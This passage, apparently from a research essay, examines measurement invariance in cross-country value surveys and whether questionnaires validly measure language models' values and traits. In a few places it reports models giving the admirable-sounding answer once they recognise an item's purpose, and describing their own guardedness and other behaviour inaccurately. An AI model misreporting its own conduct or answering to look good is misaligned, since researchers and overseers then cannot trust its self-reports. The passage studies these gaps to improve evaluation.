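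Alignment optimisation, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced in 2014 and which is unrelated to AI alignment, starts from the version of the model in which each group has its own loadings and intercepts. It then looks for the group averages and spreads that minimise the total penalty for differences between the groups, where the penalty for each difference is roughly its square root. If the gap in values is zero, the only remaining difference is 0.6, and the penalty is √0.6 = 0.77. If the gap is 0.15, three differences of 0.15 and one of 0.45 remain, and the penalty is 3√0.15 + √0.45 = 1.83. Alignment therefore estimates the gap as zero, because with square roots one large difference adds less to the penalty than several small ones.

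Suppose the four gaps are 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.6. Either the countries have equal values and the last two questions are biased, or B values tradition 0.6 more and the first two are biased. Both explanations have a penalty of 1.55, and we can't choose between them from the answers alone. We would need to know more about the questions, such as how the translators worded them.

Alignment works best when one explanation is clearly simpler than the others. Leitgöb and colleagues give a rule of thumb that fewer than 20 percent of the loadings and intercepts should differ between groups, although the method sometimes works when half of them do.

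### How much an average moves

A failed test says that the groups differ in how they answer, but anyone calculating a distance needs to know by how much. For a single question, the false part of the gap between two groups' averages is

gap in intercepts + gap in loadings × average value

where the average value is that of the group whose answers are in doubt. If one of three questions has a false gap of 0.6 and the other two have none, the average of the three is off by 0.2.

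A common effect size, dMACS, expresses such gaps in standard deviations. It squares the difference between the two groups' expected answers at each level of the value and averages the squares over the people in one group. It then divides the square root of that average by the standard deviation of the answers. If the expected answers differ by 0.6 at every level and the standard deviation is 1.2, dMACS is 0.5.

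Because dMACS squares the differences, it can be large even when the averages are unbiased. Suppose B has the same intercept as A, a lower loading and an average value of zero. People in B with strong values then give answers that are too low, and people with weak values give answers that are too high. These errors cancel in the average, but they make the spread of answers too narrow, which would affect a Wasserstein distance. Researchers should therefore report the signed effect on the average alongside dMACS.

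### Biases that the tests cannot detect

Invariance tests check whether any question works differently from the others measuring the same value. They can't distinguish a bias that shifts the answers to all of these questions together from a real difference in values. In the factor model, lowering each question's intercept by 0.5 times its loading has the same effect on the answers as lowering everyone's level of the value by 0.5.

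The reference-group effect can produce this kind of bias. People asked how important tradition is to them often compare themselves with the people around them, so a moderately traditional person may give a low rating in a very traditional country and a high rating in a secular one. Steven Heine and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2002, after questionnaires had not shown the differences between Japanese and Canadians that experts on the two cultures expected.

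If people rate themselves relative to others in their country, differences between countries will appear smaller than they are. For example, if everyone subtracts half of their country's average value from their own before answering, two countries that are 2 apart will appear to be 1 apart. If everyone subtracted the full average, all countries would have the same score. Centring, which subtracts each person's average rating, doesn't solve this, because the shift can be downwards for tradition and upwards for self-direction in the same country. One partial remedy is to have respondents in every country also rate the same invented people, which shows how people in each country use the scale.

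In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt (2025) checked whether a test would detect a bias with a known cause. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the tenth round of the European Social Survey switched from interviews to questionnaires that people filled in alone. In those nine countries, reported trust in other people and in political institutions was much lower than in the rounds before and after. Reported trust did not drop like this in the countries that kept their interviewers. People may give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer, so the two sets of countries were no longer comparable.

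Bratt applied alignment to the 23 countries that took part in all three rounds. The table shows the percentage of loadings and intercepts (strictly, the thresholds between answers) that differed between countries according to this method.

| | Before the switch | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in people | 7.6 | 6.9 | 11.4 |
| Political trust | 27.1 | 18.3 | 23.0 |

The countries looked more comparable in the round where they were actually least comparable. The invariance test did not detect a change that lowered all the trust answers together. This is good evidence against Leitgöb and colleagues' claim that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared".

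### Results for the main value surveys

In 2008 Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Shalom Schwartz tested the European Social Survey's 21-item Human Values Scale in 20 countries. They could distinguish seven values instead of ten, because answers about some neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle were too closely related. The loadings were similar enough across countries for metric invariance, but the intercepts differed too much for scalar invariance. Researchers could therefore compare how values relate to age or voting in the 20 countries, but could not generally justify comparing the countries' averages.

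The difficulty arises partly because the scale has only two questions for most values. Two questions give too little information to test a factor model of a single value, so researchers have to test several values together. Studies using the 57-item questionnaire, which has three questions per value, have found a broadly similar pattern. They support comparing relations more than comparing averages, which were comparable only for some values or some groups of countries.

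The World Values Survey indices have done worse. According to Wightman and colleagues, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods found in 2016 that the survey's value orientations lacked even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Rudnev (2016) reports in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that he and Hermann Dülmer had tried a similar test earlier, but their models failed to converge because the countries' answers differed so much.

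In 2018 Boris Sokolov examined the index of emancipative values, which Christian Welzel built from World Values Survey questions on autonomy, choice, equality and voice (having a say in public decisions). The components' loadings were not stable even over time, and the loading for voice varied by as much as 0.26 between waves of the survey.

Tao and colleagues placed OpenAI's models on a cultural map with countries such as Sweden and Egypt. The map shows a model's distance from each country in the same units, but Alemán and Woods's tests give little reason to think that a unit means the same thing in both countries.

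### Welzel's case against the tests

Welzel and Ronald Inglehart rejected this conclusion. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015), they argued that an index can be strongly related to other features of countries even if answers to its questions hardly correlate among individuals, and that those relationships are the proper test of validity. Welzel and other colleagues later developed this argument in a debate with specialists in invariance testing. The argument rests on four claims, which are best judged separately.

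One argument is that the factor model is wrong for these indices. It is a reflective model, which assumes that an underlying value causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. In a formative model, the answers make up the thing measured. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, which researchers can calculate by adding up people's drinks whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. Sokolov (2021) notes in *Comparability of Formative Measures* that the usual factor-model tests can't assess such an index, because its parts don't need to correlate strongly.

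Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that Welzel's group gives too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative. The reflective model seems right for Schwartz's values, since he describes them as motives that guide what people do and say. Comparisons using a formative index can also still be misleading. If a glass of wine is twice as large in one country, adding up glasses of wine and beer gives the wrong comparison of how much people drink, whatever the correlation between the two.

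Another claim is that many failures are side effects of scales with a fixed top and bottom. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, point out that correlations change when a country's average is close to one end. Suppose 95 percent of a country agree with one statement and 80 percent with another. Even if everyone who agrees with the second also agrees with the first, the correlation is only 0.46. If 50 and 35 percent agree, the same complete overlap gives 0.73. So the questions can have different loadings in two countries even when people in both understand them the same way.

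Meuleman and colleagues reply that factor models for ordered answers avoid this problem. These models assume a continuous opinion behind each answer, with cut-off points between the options, and estimate the correlations between the opinions instead of the answers. But these models may not always be enough. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) studied a scale of eight questions about whether society is fair, using data from 30 countries and an estimation method suited to ordered answers. Countries where nearly everyone thought the system unfair, such as Serbia and Lebanon, fitted the model badly. Only a group of countries with widely spread opinions, including the United States and Italy, reached acceptable scalar invariance. Welzel seems right that a failed test doesn't by itself show that people understood the questions differently.

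Welzel and colleagues also argue that national averages can be compared because individual errors cancel out. Random errors do, but a translation that raises everyone's answer by 0.6 also raises the average by 0.6. Whether such systematic errors matter depends on the survey. Bratt compared simple national averages of trust with scores from the alignment method, using 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. Within each survey round, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.994 or higher for trust in people and 0.983 or higher for political trust. When Bratt compared the same country over time, the correlation for political trust fell to 0.904 in the United Kingdom and 0.786 in Belgium.

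These correlations support the order of the countries more than the distances between them. Bratt warns that one or two countries can show a large discrepancy even when the correlation is 0.98. The simple averages also had narrower confidence intervals than the aligned scores, which made the gaps between countries look more certain.

The last claim is that an index must be measuring something real if it predicts what it should. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, complains that researchers dismiss indices that are strongly linked to outside measures because the questions in them don't cohere. *The Mismeasure of Culture* offers some support for the claim. Average scores on its fairness scale correlated at 0.60 with ratings of how well countries are governed. Two questions that an earlier study had dropped, partly because they failed invariance tests, were among the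 best predictors.

Meuleman and colleagues object that this argument is circular, since a correlation between countries is informative only if their scores are comparable. If rich and poor countries have the same values, but people in rich countries tend to give ratings 0.6 higher, the index will still correlate with wealth. That correlation will seem to confirm a theory that wealth changes values.

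This last objection seems decisive for distances. A correlation across 30 countries can stay strong despite considerable error in each score, and it doesn't change if every gap between countries is five times too large, but a distance depends on the size of each gap. In *The Mismeasure of Culture*, alignment reduced the standard deviation of the national averages from 0.70 to 0.14, so typical distances between countries shrank to about a fifth of their raw size. It also put Serbia and Greece slightly above India, which had one of the highest raw averages. The raw scores predicted social mobility and quality of government better than the aligned ones did, but that doesn't show that the raw distances were the right size. The aligned distances are doubtful too, because 52 percent of the loadings and intercepts differed between countries, far above the usual limit for alignment.

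### Doubts about the requirement itself

Other critics question whether comparisons need invariance at all. According to Bratt, David Funder and Gwen Gardiner argued in 2024 that the literature's "prohibitionist tone" discourages research. Scientists who collect data in several countries risk having their papers rejected for failing an invariance test, which is not required of those who study only their own students.

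Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke argued in 2023 that if the questionnaire is fixed, the average difference over its questions is meaningful even when the difference varies from one question to another. In the example with gaps of 0, 0, 0 and 0.6, that average is 0.15. Calling the last question biased assumes that the other three are unbiased. The last question may instead measure a part of tradition on which the countries really differ, in which case removing it makes the comparison worse.

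They also object that partial invariance can lead researchers to compare Poland with Germany on one set of questions and with Austria on another. If researchers choose the questions separately for each pair, the distances may not form a metric. Poland could be at distance zero from both Germany and Austria while those two are far apart, which breaks the detour rule.

This is a strong argument against correcting scores automatically, but a weaker defence of raw scores, because it doesn't help with differences unrelated to values, such as mistranslations. Robitzsch and Lüdtke accept that researchers must rule those out by other means. They suggest treating inconsistent results across questions as an additional source of uncertainty, which seems the most useful proposal for anyone calculating a distance.

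### How the errors add up in a distance

Errors that mostly cancel in an average can add up in a distance. Suppose two countries have identical values, and a survey measures ten values with two questions each. For each question, the gap between the countries' intercepts is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. The countries' averages across all 20 questions will typically differ by only 0.3/√20 ≈ 0.07.

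The Euclidean distance between the two countries' value profiles is ten times larger than the false gap between their averages. The false gap on each value has a variance of 0.3²/2 = 0.045. Positive and negative gaps partly cancel in an average, but squaring removes the signs, so they add up in a distance. Across ten values, the expected squared distance is 10 × 0.045 = 0.45, so the two countries will typically appear about 0.67 apart. Evidence that an average of many questions is robust therefore doesn't carry over to a distance calculated from the same data.

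If the errors are unrelated to the real gaps, they add the same 0.45 to any squared distance, so they distort small distances most:

| Real distance | Typical measured distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3.07 |

A researcher who can estimate the spread of the intercept gaps can subtract their expected contribution from the measured distance. This won't correct a reference-group effect, which makes groups look closer together, so the overall error can go in either direction.

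Distances that compare one question at a time are harder to check. With a single question, researchers can't tell a gap in intercepts from a gap in values, because they have no other questions to test it against. This affects many of the comparisons based on OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Researchers can still recalculate the distance, leaving out each question in turn. Where several questions measure the same value, they can also compare raw and aligned scores. If either check changes the order of the countries, the data don't support a ranking.

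Large differences between countries' scores are more likely than small ones to reflect real differences in values. Translation alone could explain the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria in Wightman and colleagues' results only if the Bulgarian wording pushed answers about half a step further from the models' answers, on average across the whole survey. That seems unlikely, although different habits of answering could contribute to the gap. These effects could easily change the order of countries that are next to each other in the ranking.

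Errors in the human scores can also change which model looks closest to a population. Suppose a population's average rating for tradition is 3.4 with the survey's translation but would be 4.0 with an accurate one. A model that answers 3.5 then looks closer than one that answers 4.0, even if both models were given the accurate wording. This comparison assumes that a model's ratings mean the same as a person's. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) disputes that assumption for personality questionnaires.

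## Whether a questionnaire measures the values of a language model

If one person rates tradition 5 out of 6 and another rates it 2, the first probably keeps more customs. Survey scores are useful because people's answers are linked to how they live. A language model's answers may not be linked to its other behavior, since it can produce a 5 because of how the options are worded or ordered. Researchers need measurement invariance between people and models to compare their scores, just as they need it between two countries.

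### What counts as a population of models

Invariance tests use the correlations between answers, so they need respondents whose answers differ. For language models, the respondents could be repeated runs of one model, one model playing many different people, or many models.

Sühr and colleagues ran one of the first such tests in 2023 and tried the first two, using a 60-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Repeated answers didn't work, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered most items the same way every time, even at higher temperatures. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each answer as 100 personas, each described by a few short statements about a person's job, diet or hobbies.

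Human answers to this questionnaire separate into five groups of items, one for each trait, but none of the language models' answers did. When Sühr and colleagues fitted five factors to the language models' answers, the comparative fit index was between 0.24 and 0.58, compared with 0.71 for people on a similar questionnaire. The usual standard is 0.95, so the human answers didn't fit well either. The language models' fit was too poor to test for equal loadings and intercepts. Yet their scores on Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently respondents answer the items on one scale, were between 0.70 and 0.94, which researchers would normally accept.

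Personas also change what the test measures, because the answers show how a model portrays people rather than what it values. These portrayals can be inaccurate. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a statistical model on the answers of simulated employees and applied it to real employees, its predictions were worse on average than guessing the mean.

Treating each model as one respondent comes closer to the question, but only a few dozen models are usually available, and many of them are versions of one another. The test also depends on differences between models. If every model had the same values, a questionnaire could fail the test even if it described each model correctly.

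### Items that point in opposite directions

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models for response bias, a tendency to answer in one direction regardless of the item's content. They relied on the fact that many personality scales include both forward-keyed items, where agreeing indicates more of the trait (such as an item about worrying a lot), and reverse-keyed items, where agreeing indicates less of it (such as one about staying calm).

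Let θ be a respondent's level of the trait, b their response bias, and m the midpoint of the scale. Leaving out random error, their average answers are

forward average = θ + b

reverse average = (2m − θ) + b

The term 2m − θ is the trait level reflected about the midpoint. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone with a trait level of 4 and no bias averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse ones.

If respondents differ only in the trait, those with higher forward averages have lower reverse averages, and the correlation between the two is −1. If they differ only in bias, both averages rise together and the correlation is +1. When they differ in both, and trait and bias are unrelated, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of b minus the variance of θ. Each average has a variance equal to the sum of the two, so

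correlation = (variance of b − variance of θ) / (variance of b + variance of θ)

Rearranging this gives the share of the variation that comes from bias, which is (1 + correlation)/2.

Meyer and colleagues calculated the correlation from a 300-item personality questionnaire, using existing answers from 20,993 people for comparison.

| Trait | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
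| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

Bias therefore accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people and 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations stayed between +0.55 and +0.74 when those models were excluded. Leaving out reverse-keyed items with negations hardly changed the result, so trouble with words like "not" doesn't explain it either.

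The study then extended the analysis to 29 instruments, including questionnaires about risk and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. In a lottery task, a respondent who always picks option B appears to like risk if B is always the riskier option. The models seemed highly consistent on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, with alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, but this consistency disappeared on balanced instruments. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' apparent consistency, compared with −0.41 for people.

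Models may still have a trait even if bias makes up a large share of the variation in their answers. Suppose all 56 models were truly agreeable to a similar degree, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the trait and 0.5 for bias. Bias would make up 86 percent of the variation even though the items measured agreeableness perfectly well. The models' estimated trait levels should then cluster well above the midpoint. But they clustered near the midpoint on every trait, as would be expected from respondents who ignore the content of the items. This supports Meyer and colleagues' view that the content had little effect on most models' answers.

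More capable models were less biased. Among the 46 models with downloadable weights, bias fell only slightly with size, but ten commercial models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, showed less bias. The commercial models' typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Across all the models, bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues suggest this is because training data contain more about personality tests. If so, some of the improvement in newer models may come from familiarity with well-known tests.

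### How the bias changes a distance

Suppose two models both have an underlying value of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, but one has a bias of +0.8 and the other −0.8. On forward-keyed items they average 4.8 and 3.2. On reverse-keyed items they average 3.8 and 2.2, which become 3.2 and 4.8 when researchers score these items by subtracting each answer from 7.

| Share of reverse-keyed items | First model | Second model | Distance |
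|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| A quarter | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Half | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The distance of 1.6 comes entirely from the choice of items. Bias can also hide a real difference. If the underlying values were 3.2 and 4.8 instead, the same biases would give both models a score of 4 on an all-forward scale.

This matters for values because the portraits in Schwartz's questionnaire are all forward-keyed, so "like me" always means the value is important. Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk, and leave open whether their findings extend to other areas. However, one reason to expect less trouble with values is that researchers often centre the scores.

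### How much centring removes

Centring removes any bias that shifts all of a respondent's scores equally, which is why model P matched the target population's profile, T, once its scores were centred. The 1.6 in the table would also disappear if the two biases applied equally to every value.

Centring doesn't fully remove a bias near the ends of the scale. A bias of +0.8 would turn T's ratings of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 into 6, 5.8, 4.8, 3.8 and 2.8, because 6 is the top of the scale. After centring, the biased ratings are still 0.72 from T's, about half as far away as R's or S's.

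Centring also fails to remove the bias if it is stronger for some values than for others. A model that adds 0.8 to its scores on three of five values is 1.39 from its unbiased profile before centring and 0.88 after. This could easily happen if a model recognises which value an item is about and gives the answer that sounds best. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that the wording of standard items makes their purpose easy to recognise. When they rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, models answered items about the same value less consistently. Meyer and colleagues' test would not detect this bias, because a model that always gives the admirable answer agrees with forward items and disagrees with reverse ones, just as a person with the trait would.

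In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) gave 17 models a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Across the models, nearly all the correlations between values were positive, even for values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. A general tendency to give high or low ratings would produce this pattern, but centring did not bring the correlations into line with the circle, so a constant bias can't be the only problem. However, with 17 models, a correlation must be almost 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero, so the data couldn't have shown the circle clearly anyway.

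### Ratings, choices and written answers

If centred questionnaire scores measure a model's priorities, similar priorities should appear when the model answers ordinary requests.

Song and colleagues checked this for eight models with downloadable weights. They took real questions that people had put to chatbots, online forums and an advice column, along with several possible replies whose links to Schwartz's values were known. They scored each value by the probability the model assigned to the replies linked to it. Two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire ranked the values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation between the questionnaires and the replies averaged only about 0.3. For the longer questionnaire, it ranged from −0.08 for one version of Qwen 3 to 0.72 for the largest version of Qwen 2.5.

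One possible explanation is that the questionnaire and the replies measure different things in people as well as in models. To test this, Song and colleagues used data from people who had filled in the questionnaire and rated how close each reply was to their own thinking. They estimated the links between replies and values from four fifths of the people and tested them on the rest. People's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with, so there was reason to expect the models' questionnaire scores and replies to agree more than they did.

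*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of ratings, choices and free writing. It covers 22 models, some of them both with and without instruction tuning, for a total of 35 configurations. Given the same 5,144 situations, each configuration rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote its own answer. Automatic scorers converted the results into profiles of Schwartz's ten values. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare all three methods.

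| Comparison | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and written answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and written answers | 0.43 |

The typical configuration chose the response it had rated higher about 73 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent. The configurations' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire, which they completed separately, had almost no relation to their written answers (0.04, from 14 configurations).

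Part of the drop for written answers may come from the scoring. Ratings and choices use the same prepared responses, so an error in labelling one affects both profiles in the same way. Written answers need new labels, and the scorers often disagreed about them. One assigned a value to only 53 percent of the answers, and another to 97 percent. Random errors should mostly average out over thousands of situations, but a scorer that labels every cautious sentence as security will distort the whole profile. Chetvergov and colleagues treat all three correlations as exploratory because the main scorer covered too few answers.

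The written answers were not arbitrary, though. When the models later had to choose between their own answer and a prepared one, all 17 configurations that met the study's standards for this test clearly preferred their own. Models may just favor their own style, but we would also expect this result if they had stable priorities that the value scores measured poorly.

### The value-action gap

Psychologists call the difference between the values people state and what they do the value-action gap. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for one in language models. They paired each of 12 countries with each of 11 topics, such as health and religion. For each of 56 values in each pair, they wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, which gave 14,784 actions. Each model stated how far it agreed with the value and separately chose one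 of the two actions.

The agreement between a model's stated values and its behaviour, measured by F1, averaged 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, the highest of the models, and 0.18 for GPT-3.5. It also varied by country. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.51 in American settings and 0.30 in Ugandan ones. A researcher who inferred a model's behaviour from its stated values would therefore be wrong more often for some countries than for others.

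These scores make the gap look larger than it is. GPT-4o-mini's statements and actions conflicted in only 15 percent of the 7,392 comparisons. Its F1 was so much lower apparently because the measure leaves out the cases where the model both endorsed a value and acted on it, which made up most of the comparisons.

A follow-up replaced the prepared actions with advice that models wrote themselves. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had four models state which of Schwartz's values they would encourage when advising someone in a given situation, and then write the advice. Another language model judged which values the advice encouraged or discouraged. On the full set of 4,941 situations, GPT-4o's agreement with its own stated values was 0.45, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. Having the models reason step by step before answering lowered agreement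 for all but Gemini 3 Flash.

The scoring is strict because it counts the model as neutral about any value its advice doesn't mention. A model might hold eight values but mention only three in a short reply. The same rule applies with and without reasoning, so comparing the two conditions is more informative than looking at the level of agreement.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) provide the human comparison that both studies above lack. They wrote 15,000 questions based on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. Each question offered four possible actions that expressed different values. Ten models and 47 Americans answered these questions and Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. Across the ten values, the correlation between centred questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. With only ten values, this difference means little.

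A weak link between questionnaire answers and choices is not in itself evidence that the questionnaire fails only for models. The choices may also be a poor measure of values. The ten models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 or more between every pair, and their average was just as close to the people's average. Two language models wrote the actions to choose from, one for each value. If the actions written for power were usually bad advice, nearly everyone would avoid them, however much they valued power. The people did differ from one another far more than the models did, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98, so the options can't have fully determined the choices. Still, the near-perfect match between the people's average and the models' is only weak evidence that they share the same values.

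### A questionnaire written for models

The questions may be at fault, because many items written for humans assume a body or a social life, and people vary in ways that models may not. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with 300 new items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. About half of the direct statements were reverse-keyed. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times.

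The questionnaire worked well by the usual internal standards. The answers formed five factors that were nearly the same in both halves of the data, with alphas of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. A panel of three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows the correlations across models.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
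|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses, is cautious) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (is original and opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

On average, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at only 0.09 with people's ratings of their behaviour. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness. People's ratings of it were the most reliable of the five traits, yet they did not correlate positively with the models' self-descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, about 70 percent of the maximum that the measurements' reliability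 would allow.

The study covers behaviour rather than values, and its replies came from only 20 different requests. But it makes human vocabulary and a lack of reverse-keyed items less likely explanations for the gap.

For responsiveness, the models' self-reports matched AI judges' ratings much better than they matched people's ratings, even after controlling for the length and formatting of the replies. With 25 models, the difference is only just statistically significant. If it is real, a researcher who checks questionnaire scores against a panel of AI judges could find good agreement where people's ratings would show none.

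### Measuring values from free text

Ye and colleagues avoided questionnaires because of these problems. Their method, Generative Psychometrics for Values, uses a language model to break a text into short statements of opinion, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights. A second model, which they trained for the purpose, classifies each statement by whether it is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes that value. The score for a value is the average over the relevant statements and ranges from −1 to 1. On test items about values that were not in its training data, the second model was about 90 percent accurate.

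Ye and colleagues applied the method to the answers that 17 models gave to open-ended dilemmas. Across models, the correlations between values fit Schwartz's circle more closely than those from the questionnaire did. The scores also predicted which of two models was safer on a separate safety test with 86 percent accuracy, compared with 57 percent for questionnaires.

Both results need some caution. The scoring model has learned from text which values go together, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the results more coherent. The circle could therefore partly reflect what the scoring model learned, not the values of the models being tested. The 86 percent accuracy was for cultural dimensions based on Hofstede's work, which predicted best of the lists they tried. With Schwartz's values the accuracy was 73 percent, and each test involved only four models.

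All 17 models scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on benevolence, but their scores on power ranged from −0.59 to 0.45, with two very small versions of Qwen scoring highest. The models would therefore be almost the same distance from any population on benevolence, and ranking them by overall distance would depend largely on other values such as power.

Using free text to compare a model with a population also requires free text from people. Ye and colleagues scored 791 blogs, but bloggers choose their own topics, while the models answered dilemmas designed to bring out particular values. A distance between the two sets of scores would partly measure this difference in task, so people would need to answer the same dilemmas.

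### Items tested on people

Another approach keeps ratings but replaces the questionnaire items. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a set of 104 real questions with five replies each, which Song and colleagues later used. They had 681 people rate how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and fill in Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire, rather than asking annotators which values each reply expresses. A reply counts as a measure of tradition, for example, if people who value tradition more tend to rate the reply as more similar to their own thoughts.

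This avoids relying on annotators' guesses, which were often wrong. When Han and colleagues tested samples from two existing datasets in the same way, only 5 percent of the items from one and 10 percent from the other were related to people's values as labelled. On the new items, 44 models generally gave the highest centred scores to benevolence, security and self-direction, and the lowest to tradition, power and achievement. Alphas ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.

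Many of the selected items may reflect chance correlations. Han and colleagues linked a reply to a value if their correlation was at least 0.3 in either direction, and about 46 people rated each reply. With that many raters, about 4 percent of replies would pass for a given value by chance. There were 520 replies and ten values, so about 220 of the 5,200 combinations would pass even if no reply were related to any value. The number that passed was 549, so up to two fifths of those could be accidental. Song and colleagues' test on people whose data had not been used to estimate the links shows that the set as a whole contains real information, but it doesn't identify which items are sound.

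The high alphas are not much reassurance either. Han and colleagues scored models using only the items with positive correlations. These items are all forward-keyed, so a general tendency to agree would make the answers look consistent. However, 263 of the 549 correlations appear to be negative, meaning that people who hold the value tend to reject the reply. The items with negative correlations could serve as reverse-keyed items. With equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for each value, researchers could apply Meyer and colleagues' test directly to values. They could also remove a constant bias without removing real differences in how strongly respondents hold their values overall.

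## How small a distance has to be to count as close

Even when there is no response bias, a distance is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Suppose similarity is 1 minus the normalised Wasserstein distance. If 70 percent of a population answer yes to a question, a model that answers by tossing a coin has a similarity of 0.8 to that population. If 95 percent answer yes, the same model gets only 0.55, so another model that gets 0.8 must have picked up something about the population's opinion.

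The formula also affects how good a score looks. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models' answers to a security survey with human answers, using two similarity scores, each with a maximum of 1. The models scored higher on the one based on Jensen-Shannon divergence than on the one based on chi-square, most of them by a wide margin. A 0.8 on one score therefore doesn't indicate the same degree of similarity as a 0.8 on the other.

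### Baselines for a single question

To illustrate some simple comparisons, suppose 1,000 people answered the five-point question from earlier, where the shares giving answers 1 to 5 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Comparison | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Two random halves of the sample | about 0.02 |
| A second country, where a fifth of people answer one step higher | 0.05 |
| Uniformly random answers | 0.10 |
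| Always answering 3 | 0.20 |

The first row is a split-half baseline. Both halves come from the same population, so the distance between them is only sampling noise. This noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 100 respondents it would be about 0.06. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove it, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out. The baseline overstates the noise somewhat, since each half contains only half the respondents. When a researcher compares the whole sample with a model's exact answer probabilities, the noise is half as large.

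A similarity of 0.8 to this population is a distance of 0.20, which is ten times the split-half baseline and twice the distance between random answers and the population.

If the aim is to match individuals instead of a population, the natural limit is how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes an earlier study that simulated 1,052 Americans and scored the simulations against this limit. If someone gives the same answer to 80 percent of questions when asked again, a simulation that matches 72 percent of their answers has reached 90 percent of the limit.

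Shuffling the data can show whether a match is specific to one population. Suppose a model imitates people from 30 countries. A researcher can measure the distance between its "German" answers and those of real Germans, do the same for the other countries, then match the imitations to countries at random and measure again. If the average distance hardly changes, the imitations contain little that is specific to each country, even if the distances are small.

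### Scoring models against random answers

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built the random answerer into their score:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / random answerer's distance from people)

The distance is total variation, the share of people who would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match. A perfect match scores 100 and random answers score 0. On the five-point question above, a model that always answered 3 would score −200, because its total variation from the population is 0.6 and the random answerer's is 0.2. When people are evenly spread over the options, the random answerer's distance is zero and the score is undefined. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the random answerer's average distance over a whole dataset.

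In one study, 45 models had to predict how a described group of people would answer questions from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic games. A score of 100 meant a perfect prediction, and 0 meant one no better than random answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8, so its predictions were still about 59 percent as far from people's answers as random ones. Ten models scored below zero. Larger models generally did better, but giving models more time to reason did not help. Newer models may well score higher, since the best ones in the study date from early 2025.

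These scores measure how well models predict people's answers, not how close the models' own priorities are to people's, but the same correction works for both. It would make results from different surveys easier to compare because it accounts for how well random answers do on each one.

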